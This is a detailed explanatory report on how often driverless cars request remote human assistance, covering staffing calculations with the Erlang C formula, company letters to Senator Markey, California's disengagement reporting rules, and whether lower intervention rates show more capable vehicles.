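| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned rule than with fixed thresholds, and it explored 14% more ground. Its navigation software was the same in all three conditions. The session without alerts had the lowest possible rate but the worst result, because participants had to notice for themselves that the robot was in trouble.

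Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the help itself made the difference. In simulation, they replayed 40 situations twice, once with a person's waypoint and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with help. An operator could replay logged requests the same way to find out which were worth sending.

The experiment was small, and most participants were novices. It also measured ground covered, which is very different from road safety because a robot that fails in a field usually just stands still. The experiment is good evidence that the number of requests depends on the rule for asking as well as on the robot, but it does not show how far a robotaxi company could safely cut its requests.

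*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of safety in robots that handle objects, defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps during which the robot is stopping or asking for help, averaged over many runs. Because this rate depends heavily on calibration and the choice of threshold, the paper recommends publishing it with a description of the detector and its calibration data. A robotaxi company that followed this advice would have to publish what triggers a request for help and how it checked the trigger, as well as the number of requests.

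### Requests made as a precaution

In Waymo's letter, McNamara says that its cars send some requests when they could confidently proceed, and calls these requests "a helpful safety redundancy". Waymo does not say what share of its requests they make up.

A Waymo car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, so many of its requests take little more than a few seconds of an agent's time. A Motional car stops first, so each of its requests delays the passenger. If both companies' cars asked whenever help was likely to be worth the time it took, Waymo's would ask more often, even if they drove equally well.

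In the invented example, asking in easy scenes did harm even if requests were free, because the car followed agents who made more mistakes there than it did. Suppose instead that the agent only confirms the car's plan, and the car goes ahead only when both agree. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, the 9 errors in easy scenes almost disappear, because the agent would have to approve one of the 9 bad plans by mistake. In exchange, the agents would wrongly reject about 180 good plans, and the company would have to handle 90,000 extra requests. Waymo's ADS can reject advice, so the company has at least some of this protection, but it hasn't published how the software weighs an agent's answer against its own plan.

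For some alerts, the operator's answer doesn't affect what the car does next. When a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts an operator to confirm the collision, but Waymo designed the car to pull over whether or not the operator does. Waymo doesn't say in the letter whether it counts these alerts as requests.

Precautionary requests can cause delays when many cars make them at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but that they sometimes asked an agent to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, agents fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

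Asking for help became much more disruptive just when the most cars were asking. A confirmation that normally takes seconds can leave a car standing in an intersection when hundreds of others are in the queue. A threshold for asking that is sensible for isolated requests can therefore be much too low when one event affects the whole fleet.

Waymo said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now "refining them to match our current scale". This is unusually direct public evidence that an operator sets its request rules partly according to the size of its fleet. InsideEVs reported that the update would give the cars more context about regional outages, and Smart Cities Dive reported that it would let them cross dark intersections "more decisively". Better information improves the system by making mistakes less likely, whereas acting more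 decisively on the same information would only raise the threshold for asking. Both would reduce the number of requests, and Waymo has not published how much of the change came from each.

### Where cars drive and how long they wait

An operator can also change the rate without changing the threshold, by deciding where and when its cars drive. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. While parked, the cars would not have needed help with dark traffic signals. Zoox says in its letter that its measures for when agents are too busy include making fewer robotaxis available. Charging more for trips into districts where cars often need help could have a similar effect.

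Avoiding hard places can cut requests sharply without making the fleet much safer. Suppose the invented car asks for help only in hard scenes, and its operator closes an area that contains half of them. If easy scenes replace them, the car's requests fall from one every 1,000 miles to one every 2,000, but its errors fall only from 56 to 55. The drop in errors is small because agents were already handling the hard scenes, and most of the errors came from medium ones, where the car never asked for help.

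The last control is how long a car waits before it asks for help. Suppose 1,000 cars stop behind delivery vans, and half of the remaining vans drive off every 20 seconds. If the cars ask immediately, they send 1,000 requests. If they wait 20 seconds, they send 500, and if they wait a minute, they send 125. Lengthening the wait from 20 seconds to a minute would cut requests by 75%, but the 125 cars still stuck would each get help 40 seconds later.

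## How operators choose a target rate

An operator's target intervention rate depends on how many requests the agents on duty can handle, what those agents cost per mile, and how long passengers and other traffic have to wait. None of the seven companies gave Senator Markey a target.

The companies' letters cover agents' capacity in the most detail. Waymo uses its request figures to schedule staff. In Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, McNamara writes that he expects the rate per mile to keep falling and that staffing levels "will change accordingly". Waymo therefore plans around a forecast, which works much like a target because too few agents will be on duty if the cars request help more often than expected.

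Zoox monitors how busy its agents are in real time. When they are too busy, it can bring in more agents, transfer sessions to another center, or make fewer robotaxis available. With a fixed number of agents, a company that halves its intervention rate can run about twice as many cars, so a fast-growing company may want a lower rate even if agents are cheap.

A company that shortens its remote sessions can also handle a higher intervention rate with the same staff, although an agent in a hurry may approve a bad plan. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect to a car and resolve its request.

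### How many agents a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars averages 12 mph and needs one answered session every 20 miles. The cars cover 12,000 miles an hour and generate 600 sessions. If each session lasts 30 seconds, they take 300 minutes of agents' time, enough to keep five agents busy for the full hour.

Five agents would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Several cars may request help within the same few seconds, and agents can't use earlier idle time to handle those requests. Call centers have the same problem and often solve it with the Erlang C formula, which A. K. Erlang published in 1917. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) applied the formula to remote operators.

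Let a be the load, measured in agents' worth of work, and m the number of agents on duty. The chance that a request has to wait is

**P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + X), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a).**

With nine agents and a load of five, X is about 12.1 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 138.3. The chance of waiting is therefore 12.1/150.4, or about 8%. The chance of waiting longer than t seconds is this figure multiplied by e^(−(m − a)t/s), where s is the average session length in seconds. The multiplier is 0.26 for ten seconds, so about 2% of requests wait longer than ten seconds and agents answer the other 98% in time.

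The table shows the results for different numbers of agents, at an invented cost of $30 per agent-hour.

| Agents | Share of time busy | Answered within 10 seconds | Average wait | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 58% | 17.6 seconds | 1.50 cents |
| 7 | 71% | 83% | 4.9 seconds | 1.75 cents |
| 8 | 63% | 94% | 1.7 seconds | 2.00 cents |
| 9 | 56% | 98% | 0.6 seconds | 2.25 cents |
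| 10 | 50% | 99% | 0.2 seconds | 2.50 cents |

Agents who answer quickly are idle for much of their shift. A manager who saw nine agents busy only 56% of the time might cut three, but the average wait would then rise almost thirtyfold.

The formula assumes that any agent can take any request. Waymo's agents can only take the types of request they are certified for, which splits the pool. If the invented fleet divided its work equally between two groups that could not cover for each other, each group would need six agents to answer about 98% of requests within ten seconds. The fleet would then need 12 agents instead of nine for the same cars and intervention rate.

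The formula also assumes that every car waits until an agent answers. Real cars often resolve their own requests, which shortens the queue.

Agents also need breaks. May Mobility's agents are active for 6 hours and 55 minutes of each shift of 7 hours and 45 minutes. If the hypothetical fleet paid for breaks in the same proportion, its cost would rise from 2.25 to about 2.5 cents a mile. To keep nine seats filled around the clock, it would need about 44 people working five shifts a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

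### How fast is fast enough

The number of agents needed depends heavily on how long a car can safely wait. According to Goodall, a typical call center aims to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Seven agents would meet that target for the invented fleet. He considered it too loose for vehicles that may ask a person to take over in a dangerous situation, so he looked for a stricter one in aviation.

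Goodall reasoned that an unanswered request leaves a car without a driver, much as a medical emergency would. From records of US airline pilots who became incapacitated in flight, he estimated one such event per 4.3 million pilot-hours. He concluded that cars should ask for help and find no agent free no more often than that. The highest acceptable chance that a request has to wait is therefore the medical event rate divided by the request rate. A car that asked once every 397 hours, his estimate from Waymo's 2018 disengagement reports, could find all agents busy about once in 11,000 requests.

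The hypothetical car requests help once every 100 minutes, so the stricter standard allows all agents to be busy for only about one in 2.6 million requests. By the Erlang formula, its fleet would need 20 agents to meet that standard, at a cost of 5 cents a mile. The looser standard would require seven agents at the same request rate.

Goodall modeled a single pool of operators serving every vehicle in the United States. Tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators, because random peaks in a pool of thousands are small compared with the average load. A company with nine agents does not get this benefit.

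His medical standard suits a system that needs a person to take over immediately. It is probably too strict for a car that can stop safely by itself, though a car stopped in a traffic lane still needs a response fairly soon. A company that wants to justify a longer response time has to show what its cars do while they wait.

### What a lower rate saves

With one remote session every 20 miles, the hypothetical fleet needs nine agents, who cost 2.25 cents a mile. If its cars needed help half as often, six agents would still answer about 98% of requests within ten seconds, and the cost would fall by 0.75 cents to 1.5 cents a mile.

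Halving the rate reduces the number of agents by only a third because a small team needs proportionally more spare capacity. Halving it again, to one session every 80 miles, saves another half a cent, and a further halving to one every 160 miles saves a quarter of a cent. Each step may well be harder to engineer than the last, since the remaining problems are likely to be rarer and stranger.

With the first halving, the operator would need three fewer agents, saving just under $800,000 a year even if the fleet drove around the clock. A fleet ten times as large would save roughly $7 million a year from the same improvement. The software work costs about the same in both cases, so a larger operator has more reason to aim for a lower rate.

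Vogt made the best-known argument for stopping reductions in remote assistance early. He claimed that Cruise, whose cars were under assistance 2–4% of the time, would save little by cutting that share much further. According to Teslarati, he also said that human review was especially useful in certain situations.

Cruise's staffing ratio allows a rough check. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars would cost $1.50 to $2 per car-hour, or about 13 to 17 cents a mile at 12 mph. A driver in each car at the same wage would cost $2.50 a mile, so Cruise would already have avoided 93–95% of that expense. Halving the number of assistants would have avoided only about another 3% of the driver cost.

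Vogt was therefore probably right that remote assistance was a minor cost compared with a driver's wages. But the total grows with the number of miles driven. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, 6 cents a mile would come to about $12.5 million a year. His argument also considers only what Cruise paid, not the time that passengers and other road users spent waiting.

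The saving also depends on how a company lowers the rate. If better software resolves the difficult scenes, the company keeps the whole saving. If the company instead raises the threshold for requesting help, some cars may get stuck and need a recovery crew. In the invented fleet, the first halving avoids 300 sessions and saves $90 an hour. If a crew visit costs $150, that saving disappears once one in 500 of the avoided sessions leads to a visit.

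### Who pays for the delay

If the cars stop whenever they need help, as Motional's do, an average of five of the invented fleet's 1,000 cars would be stopped while an agent helps them. With nine agents, cars would almost never have to queue, but with six, an average of three more would be waiting for a reply, and about 8% of requests would go unanswered for over a minute.

If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a 30-second stop costs the passenger about 17 cents, or 0.8 cents a mile at one stop every 20 miles. If the stopped car also holds up ten people behind it, their lost time costs another 8.3 cents a mile, more than three times what the operator pays its nine agents per mile.

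An operator loses money from delays only if its passengers notice them and choose another service. It pays nothing for the time of people stuck behind its stopped car. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore tolerate more stops than the public would want, unless a city or regulator made it pay for them. Neither Waymo nor Zoox mentions delays to other traffic when describing how it plans its staffing.

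The balance is different for cars that keep driving while they wait for an answer. A Waymo car that gets an answer before it reaches the obstacle delays nobody, so a target based on delay should limit the number and length of stops rather than the total number of requests. A company could meet a target for total requests by cutting only those that cause no delay.

### When many cars ask at once

The Erlang formula also assumes that cars request help independently of one another. That assumption fails when one event affects the whole fleet, like the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. If each car in the hypothetical fleet requested help ten times as often, about 100 requests would arrive in the first minute, and the nine agents could answer 18 of them.

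The queue would keep growing until about 820 cars were waiting and the remaining 180 were sending requests only as fast as the agents could answer them. The average wait would be about 45 minutes, assuming that no car solved its own problem or gave up. To answer 98% of requests within ten seconds during such a surge, the operator would need nearly 60 agents. Keeping that many on duty all the time would cost more than 14 cents a mile.

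Few operators would pay that much to cover a rare event. Taking cars off the road, as Zoox says it would, is cheaper, but it works best before the cars are stuck. The operator could also change the software so that it no longer sends agents questions that always get the same answer. An average of one intervention every 20 miles is little help in judging whether nine agents can handle the worst hour of the year, whichever option the operator chooses.

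Goodall tested a milder emergency, in which an extra million vehicles joined the 17.7 million already on US roads at the busiest hour of the night shift. This raised demand by less than 6%, but 57% of requests had to wait and the average wait rose to eight seconds. During the day shift's busiest hour, when more operators were on duty, 16% of requests had to wait, on average for less than a second. A very large pool of operators can run close to full capacity in normal times, so even a small unexpected increase uses up its spare capacity. Goodall optimistically assumed that each vehicle would request help no more often than usual during the emergency.

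Requests can also arrive together by design. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied look-ahead assistance in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. When a car approaches an uncertain situation, software simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each to a different operator. The car then has a set of human answers to choose from when it gets there. Simulating more scenarios makes it more likely that one matches what happens, and sending the same scenario to several operators can catch individual mistakes.

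One request from a car can therefore occupy many people at once. Daw and colleagues point out that an operator must then decide whether having enough staff means being able to answer at least some of the scenarios immediately or all of them. The two standards are the same when requests arrive one at a time, but answering every scenario in a large batch immediately takes more people.

For example, if the invented fleet sent its 600 questions an hour in groups of five, the average load would still be five agents. But the standard deviation of the number of busy agents would rise from 2.2 to 3.9, assuming there were always enough agents to answer immediately. An operator that staffed for two standard deviations above the average would need about 13 agents instead of nine or ten.

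Daw and colleagues concluded that remote support already needed far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. Their request rate, which they based on disengagements, was far too low, but the conclusion still holds for ordinary assistance because each Cruise assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. It is much weaker for the researchers' look-ahead system, because if every Cruise session had required ten people for the same length of time, each person could have covered only about two cars.

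### What Waymo's staffing reveals

Outsiders sometimes try to run the calculation backwards and infer a company's intervention rate from its staffing. With about 70 agents on duty, Waymo's fleet drives about 340 miles per agent-hour. If agents were busy half the time, the distance between answered sessions would depend on how long a session lasted:

| Average session | Sessions per agent-hour | Miles per session |
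|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 180 | 1.9 |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 5.7 |
| 120 seconds | 15 | 23 |

The assumption that agents are busy half the time is also a guess. There would be one session every 1.2 miles if they were busy 80% of the time with 10-second sessions, and one every 57 miles if they were busy 20% of the time with two-minute sessions. Some of the 70 agents may also belong to the Event Response Team and spend their time on collisions and towing. If 20 did, each remaining agent would cover about 476 miles of fleet driving an hour, and the middle estimate would rise from 5.7 to 7.9 miles.

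Waymo's staffing alone doesn't rule out that its cars need answers as often as Cruise's cars opened sessions in 2023. One 40-second session every 4.5 miles would keep Waymo's agents busy about 84% of the time. A single pool of 70 agents could work at that pace and still answer over 99% of requests within ten seconds, according to the Erlang formula. This would be difficult in practice, because demand varies through the day and not every agent can take every request. But it is possible given the published numbers, so they are no evidence that Waymo's rate is much better than Cruise's was.

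The ratio of vehicles to agents has the same weakness. Futurism put Waymo's ratio at roughly 41, slightly below the correct figure of 43, and took it as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time.

The ratio of agents to cars limits how much time cars can spend with an agent. In the *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, a remote operator deals with only one vehicle at a time. If this is also true of Waymo, its 70 agents can help at most 70 of its 3,000 cars at once, or 2.3%.

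But many of those cars are parked or charging. Four million miles a week averages about 8 mph per car, including time parked or charging. If the cars average 16 mph when they drive, about half are on the road at any moment, and each agent covers about 21 of them. At 12 mph, two-thirds are on the road, and each agent covers about 28.

Cruise's ratio of 15 to 20 cars per assistant looks much worse than Waymo's 43, but the gap is smaller if Cruise counted only cars on the road. If Waymo's moving cars average 16 mph, agents could be helping at most about 4–5% of them at once. This supports Futurism's point about time, but agents could still step in often if each session is very short.

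A company can also improve its ratio of cars to agents just by growing. The hypothetical fleet has 111 cars per agent. If it had ten times as many cars, each needing help as often as before, it would need fewer than 60 agents, rather than the 90 required at the old ratio. It would then have about 170 cars per agent, an improvement of about half with no change in the software.

The number of vehicles per person also depends on which staff a company counts. The *Control Center Framework* separates remote operators from fleet managers, who watch many vehicles and coordinate routes. It cites an argument that one person cannot do both jobs at once, because understanding one vehicle's situation takes too much attention. A company that counted only the people who answer requests would report more vehicles per person than one that also counted fleet managers.

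Estimates for the whole country vary even more. Using Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate, Goodall calculated that between 4,074 and 37,538 remote operators could support all US driving, depending on whether a takeover lasted one minute or ten. If vehicles instead requested help once an hour, the range would be 1.4 million to 14.4 million. About 4.4 million people in the United States worked as drivers when he wrote. He acknowledged that disengagements were only a substitute for the real request rate, which nobody knew. His calculation shows how staffing responds to the request rate, but it can't predict how many people the industry will need.

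### Aurora's published target

Aurora has published a numerical target for how often its trucks need help, but the target covers only on-site help, not remote help. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines its Autonomy Performance Indicator as a percentage of miles driven on its first commercial route, between Dallas and Houston. Miles count toward the percentage if the truck needed no support from a person on board or at the roadside, if it drove itself with remote input, or if it received on-site support that Aurora later judged unnecessary, partly through simulation.

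A truck could therefore need remote advice on every mile and still score 100%. Aurora says it lowers the score for on-site support because this will be the most expensive kind of support. That makes sense for a trucking company, since sending a crew to a highway takes far longer than giving advice remotely.

Aurora's indicator reached 99% of miles at the end of 2023, and the company then turned to a harder measure, the share of loads that needed no on-site support at any point. If 100 trucks each drove 200 miles and 20 of them needed support for 10 miles each, the indicator would be 99%, but only 80% of loads would have needed no support. A customer waiting for a delivery would probably care more about the share of loads.

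Aurora expected the share of loads to reach about 90% by its commercial launch, planned for April 2025. In a late 2024 account of its preparations, the company explained that it never expected 100%, because even a perfect driver cannot replace a blown tire. It did not explain why 90% was enough. Aurora used a separate measure to track progress on its safety case, the body of evidence that its trucks are acceptably safe, so the 90% was a performance goal, not a safety standard.

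In the last quarter of 2024, 79% of Aurora's loads needed no on-site support. Aurora blamed a software problem in the first two weeks for lowering the figure and reported 88% for the rest of the quarter. If it carried about the same number of loads each week, only around 30% needed no on-site support during those two weeks. Aurora's *1Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) still reported the measure as evidence of strong performance on the road.

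## Whether a lower rate shows a more capable vehicle

Companies and their critics both use the rate of remote help to judge how capable driverless cars are. Waymo credits a fall in its requests per mile to improvements in its automated driving system, while Senator Markey argues that frequent help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. Both rely on the premise that cars request help when they cannot handle a situation. If the request threshold, the roads and the counting rule stay the same, a car that requests help less often must be handling more situations by itself.

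A capable car here means one that can handle most situations alone at a given standard of accuracy. The standard matters because any car could drive without help if it were allowed to make enough mistakes. A lower rate of remote interventions can show that a car is more capable in a controlled test, but the rates that companies have made public are much weaker evidence.

### Requests that don't match the car's ability

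Waymo's cars sometimes ask for context when they can confidently proceed without it, and some questions have nothing to do with driving. Suppose 6,000 of a fleet's 10,000 monthly requests are unnecessary. If better software halves the number of situations the cars can't handle, total requests fall 20%, to 8,000. If the company instead leaves the driving software unchanged and eliminates half of the unnecessary requests, the total falls 30%, to 7,000. Judged by the rate alone, the second change would seem to be more progress.

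The opposite mistake, failing to detect a difficulty, is more serious. The car then sends no request, and Koopman considers such failures a cause of many robotaxi incidents. Software that got worse at detecting difficulty would therefore request help less often, even with the same threshold, roads and counting rule. In the earlier example of a car that misclassified 200 of its 1,000 hard scenes as easy, requests fell by 2% while errors rose by a third.

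A lower request rate therefore shows a more capable car only if the car makes no more mistakes than before in the scenes where it doesn't request help. The rate can't confirm this, because those scenes produce no requests. Ren and colleagues' kitchen test met this condition, because the two language models produced correct plans equally often.

### A comparison that would work

A developer can get close to these conditions by testing one software change at a time. Suppose it runs the old and new versions on alternate days over the same routes, for 100,000 miles each. The old version sends 1,000 requests and the new one sends 900. If requests are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the new version probably does send fewer requests.

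The developer also has to keep the threshold equivalent between versions. Leaving the setting unchanged may not be enough, because a software update may change how the car estimates its own risk. If the old version rated a scene at 0.4% and the new one rates it at 0.2%, a threshold of 0.3% will produce a request for remote help only from the old version. The new version may handle the scene better, or it may just give lower estimates. The developer can only tell which by comparing each version's estimates with how often its plans were wrong.

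It could start with the scenes where the old version would have asked for help and the new one did not. Suppose it finds 100 of these, and reviewers judge the new version's plan correct in every one. The true error rate in such scenes could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, which is ten times the threshold. To rule out an error rate above 0.3%, the reviewers would need about 1,000 scenes without a mistake.

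At 100 scenes per 100,000 miles, collecting 1,000 scenes takes a million miles. Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than two days in February 2026. Nuro, which licenses its driving software to carmakers and mobility companies, had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles in total, according to its letter to Senator Markey. A small developer would have to rely much more on simulation to show that a lower request rate was due to better driving.

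A comparison in which more than the software changed can still be convincing if the other changes should have raised the rate. If a company set its cars to request help more readily, sent them onto harder roads and still received fewer requests per mile, its software probably improved. If the cars requested help less readily or drove on easier roads, those changes could explain the lower rate without any improvement in the software. Comparing two companies is harder because they may differ in when their cars request help, which roads they drive on and how they count requests.

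### California's disengagement reports

California tried to use a similar measure for more than a decade. From 2014 it required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement under those rules as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after a technology failure, or because safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, the definition covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

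News outlets compared the companies' rates. For 2019, the article *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data* gave Waymo 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles (about one every 13,200 miles) and Cruise 0.082 (about one every 12,200 miles).

That difference is too small to rank the two companies. Waymo drove 1.45 million miles and Cruise 831,040, so the rates are based on only about 110 and 68 disengagements. If both companies' cars had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time.

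Cruise's miles per disengagement changed much more, rising by 134% in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020). Yet Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, wrote in January 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial deployment. Waymo posted on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish it from competitors. Vogt's criticism is more credible than it would have been from a company whose rate was getting worse, which would have had an obvious interest in discrediting the metric.

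One problem with the metric was that companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. According to the article *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, the definition of these takeovers was vague enough for companies to leave out events that might have qualified. Its example is a Cruise car that ran a red light in San Francisco after the safety driver had taken control.

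The total also combined very different problems. In an early report, Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Technology failures, which included broken wires and odd sensor readings, accounted for 272 of these, and drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons. If wiring faults had caused half of the technology failures, Google could have cut its total by about 40% by fixing the wires, without improving how its software drove.

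The reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A company could therefore have tested its most difficult routes elsewhere and reported a lower rate in California. The reports also left out driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. Companies with testing permits logged a total of just over nine million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper.

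Ranking companies by disengagements gave them a reason to want fewer takeovers. If safety drivers wait a second longer before taking over, the car will sometimes correct itself and the count will fall, but sometimes the driver will act too late. A developer that wants safe tests should tell its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, even though this makes its rate look worse.

Disengagements had one advantage over remote requests as evidence of capability. A safety driver could step in when the software failed to detect a problem, so disengagement reports included some undetected problems. A count of requests from driverless cars omits them.

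### What replaced the reports

The rules California adopted on April 28, 2026 ended the disengagement reporting requirement. When the DMV released its annual reports that February, it had cautioned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the agency no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance.

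Companies had asked the California DMV to replace disengagement reports, saying that disengagements often happened for routine or discretionary reasons, especially with a safety driver on board. By December 2025 the agency had agreed, partly to avoid what its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* calls "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". The companies' criticism of the metric was mostly right, though they also had an interest in ending reports that could embarrass them.

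California's DMV could have tightened the definition instead. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for an earlier rulemaking, on testing without a driver, records that a commenter asked it to give companies more direction so that their reports would be more specific and consistent.

The DMV's own account of the old rule shows the need for that direction. In its 2026 statement, the agency describes the rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the definition in the Assembly's paper covers only technology failures and takeovers required for safety. If the regulator's description didn't match the definition, companies may well have interpreted the definition differently too.

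Under the new rules, companies that test with a safety driver must send monthly reports of system failures, which are cases where the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the ADS from driving reliably. For driverless cars, companies must report immobilizations, where a car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. They must also report hard braking during tests, and miles traveled so the DMV can calculate a rate. The DMV gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting.

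Companies still use their own judgment when reporting system failures. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's path while all its sensors are working, and the safety driver takes over. One company might report this as degraded performance, while another might treat it as a cautious driver stepping in early.

Neither report counts successful remote assistance. Under the new definition, a stop is not an immobilization if the car moves again after an agent gives advice, however long the stop lasted. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly's paper. Waymo would not have to report any of those stops that ended after an agent gave advice. Immobilization reports must include what the company tried before somebody drove the car, so they may show when remote advice failed, but they can't show how often it worked.

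### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Markey's inquiry of February 2026 was the most direct public attempt to get the missing figures. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported his finding that none of the seven companies had disclosed its rate. Their letters confirm this, though the companies avoided the question in different ways.

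| Company | What it wrote about the rate | Reason for giving no figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies | Operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | It changes continually as the technology progresses | Figures are not comparable, and are confidential |
| Motional | No rate, but a change in the mix of interactions | None |
| Nuro | Nothing | Details could compromise security, privacy or confidential information |
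| Tesla | Nothing; its letter skips the question | Some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | The raw number is not material, and the data are trade secrets |
| Zoox | Nothing | None |

Only May Mobility and Waymo specifically claimed that the answer to this question was confidential. Aurora offered to brief the senator's staff while protecting its proprietary information, and Tesla said it would discuss alternatives to a public answer. Those offers might have helped the senator assess the companies, but the public still couldn't have checked their claims of progress.

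### Motional's static obstacles

Motional came closest to giving evidence of improvement when it reported that the share of its remote interactions involving static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026.

These shares limit how the rate for static obstacles could have changed, though they don't show the overall rate. For example, suppose Motional's cars had 100 remote interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of which involved static obstacles.

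| Invented total per 1,000 miles in 2026 | Static obstacles (6%) | Everything else (94%) | Change in static obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 0.6 | 10 | Down 99% |
| 100 | 6 | 94 | Down 93% |
| 1,500 | 90 | 1,410 | None |

The share of interactions about static obstacles fell by a factor of 15, so these interactions became rarer per mile unless the total rate rose at least fifteenfold. Such a large rise seems unlikely, although Motional has not published enough to exclude it. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that its cars had fewer interactions per mile about static obstacles, but much weaker evidence that they had fewer overall.

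The reason for the fall is less certain. Motional credits better obstacle avoidance, but a higher threshold for requesting help with obstacles, or routes with fewer of them, would also explain it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Motional typically operates with in-person supervision. If more of its cars had somebody on board in 2026 than in 2022, that person might have resolved situations that would otherwise have gone to a remote agent.

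Motional describes how remote help could improve its software. The company logs the plans agents have reviewed and can combine them with data from the car to train the ADS. If agents repeatedly approve the same way around a double-parked truck, the software can learn to take that path without requesting help. This would make the vehicle more capable if the agents' decisions were right. But if they had routinely approved a path slightly too close to pedestrians, the software might learn that too, and its requests would fall just as fast.

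Motional could make its claim much stronger by publishing the number of interactions per mile about static obstacles for both years. It would also have to show that the cars had driven in comparable places and had handled the obstacles correctly when they got no remote help.

### Whether Waymo's claims are consistent

Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" while citing the fall in requests per mile as progress. It also told the senator that publishing the data he wanted would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress, which is hard to reconcile with calling the number immaterial.

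Part of the answer may be that Waymo was referring to the total number of requests, which could rise as the fleet grew even if each car requested help less often. The total alone would therefore reveal little about the software. However, the senator had suggested sessions per mile or per trip as examples of what he wanted, and an objection to the total would not address those rates.

Waymo's engineers may still learn something from a fall in the rate, because they know where the cars drove, when the cars were programmed to request help, and how many requests agents answered. Outsiders don't have that information, so they can't tell what caused the fall. Waymo also hasn't told them how large it was or when it happened.

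The trade-secret argument is harder to reconcile with the claim that requests are not material. Waymo calls the data the senator requested "trade secrets related to the performance of our ADS". If competitors could learn about Waymo's engineering from these figures without knowing its threshold, independent engineers and regulators probably could too.

The claims would be consistent if the sensitive information were something other than the number of requests. Senator Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, which could reveal much more about how often the software was wrong. Waymo could treat that proportion as a secret and still consider the number of requests uninformative, but then publishing the number would reveal little about its engineering.

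Waymo also says in its letter that disclosure would reveal its strategies for scaling up its operations. A competitor that knew how often agents answered requests, and how quickly that was changing, could estimate how many agents Waymo would need in a new city and what they would cost. This is a plausible commercial reason to withhold the data, whatever the figures show about driving, but it doesn't support Waymo's claim that the number of requests is immaterial.

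### The case for publishing the rates

According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that autonomous vehicle companies keep their remote operations secret because openness would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She said that if people knew how often agents interacted with the cars, they would see how far away truly autonomous vehicles still were.

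The companies' silence about their rates gives her view some support. If a low rate were convincing proof of capability, the company with the lowest rate would have a good reason to publish it. Silence would then make its competitors look worse, so the next best might publish too. None of the seven published its rate, even though Waymo cites favorable crash statistics in the same letter.

A company's silence about its remote intervention rate doesn't show that the rate is high. Without a shared definition of an intervention, a company with a low rate might expect competitors to dismiss it as the result of selective counting. The dispute over Cruise's figures in 2023 also gave companies a reason to be cautious about publishing their own.

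Even a high rate would not prove Cummings's point by itself, because it could come from cars that often get stuck or from capable cars that request confirmation they rarely need. She would be right if most requests came from cars that could not have continued correctly alone. To show whether that is so, a company would have to publish how often its cars needed the answer as well as how often they requested one.

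Senator Edward J. Markey's case is mainly about accountability. His report argues that companies have made bold claims about safety and autonomy, so the public deserves to know how much their cars rely on people. This argument does not require the rate to be a perfect measure of capability. A company that advertises a car as driving itself should be able to say how often a person helps it, and it can publish its definition and explain the precautionary requests alongside the number. In a statement about the inquiry, Markey's office said he was calling on NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate and was working on legislation to restrict how companies use remote operators.

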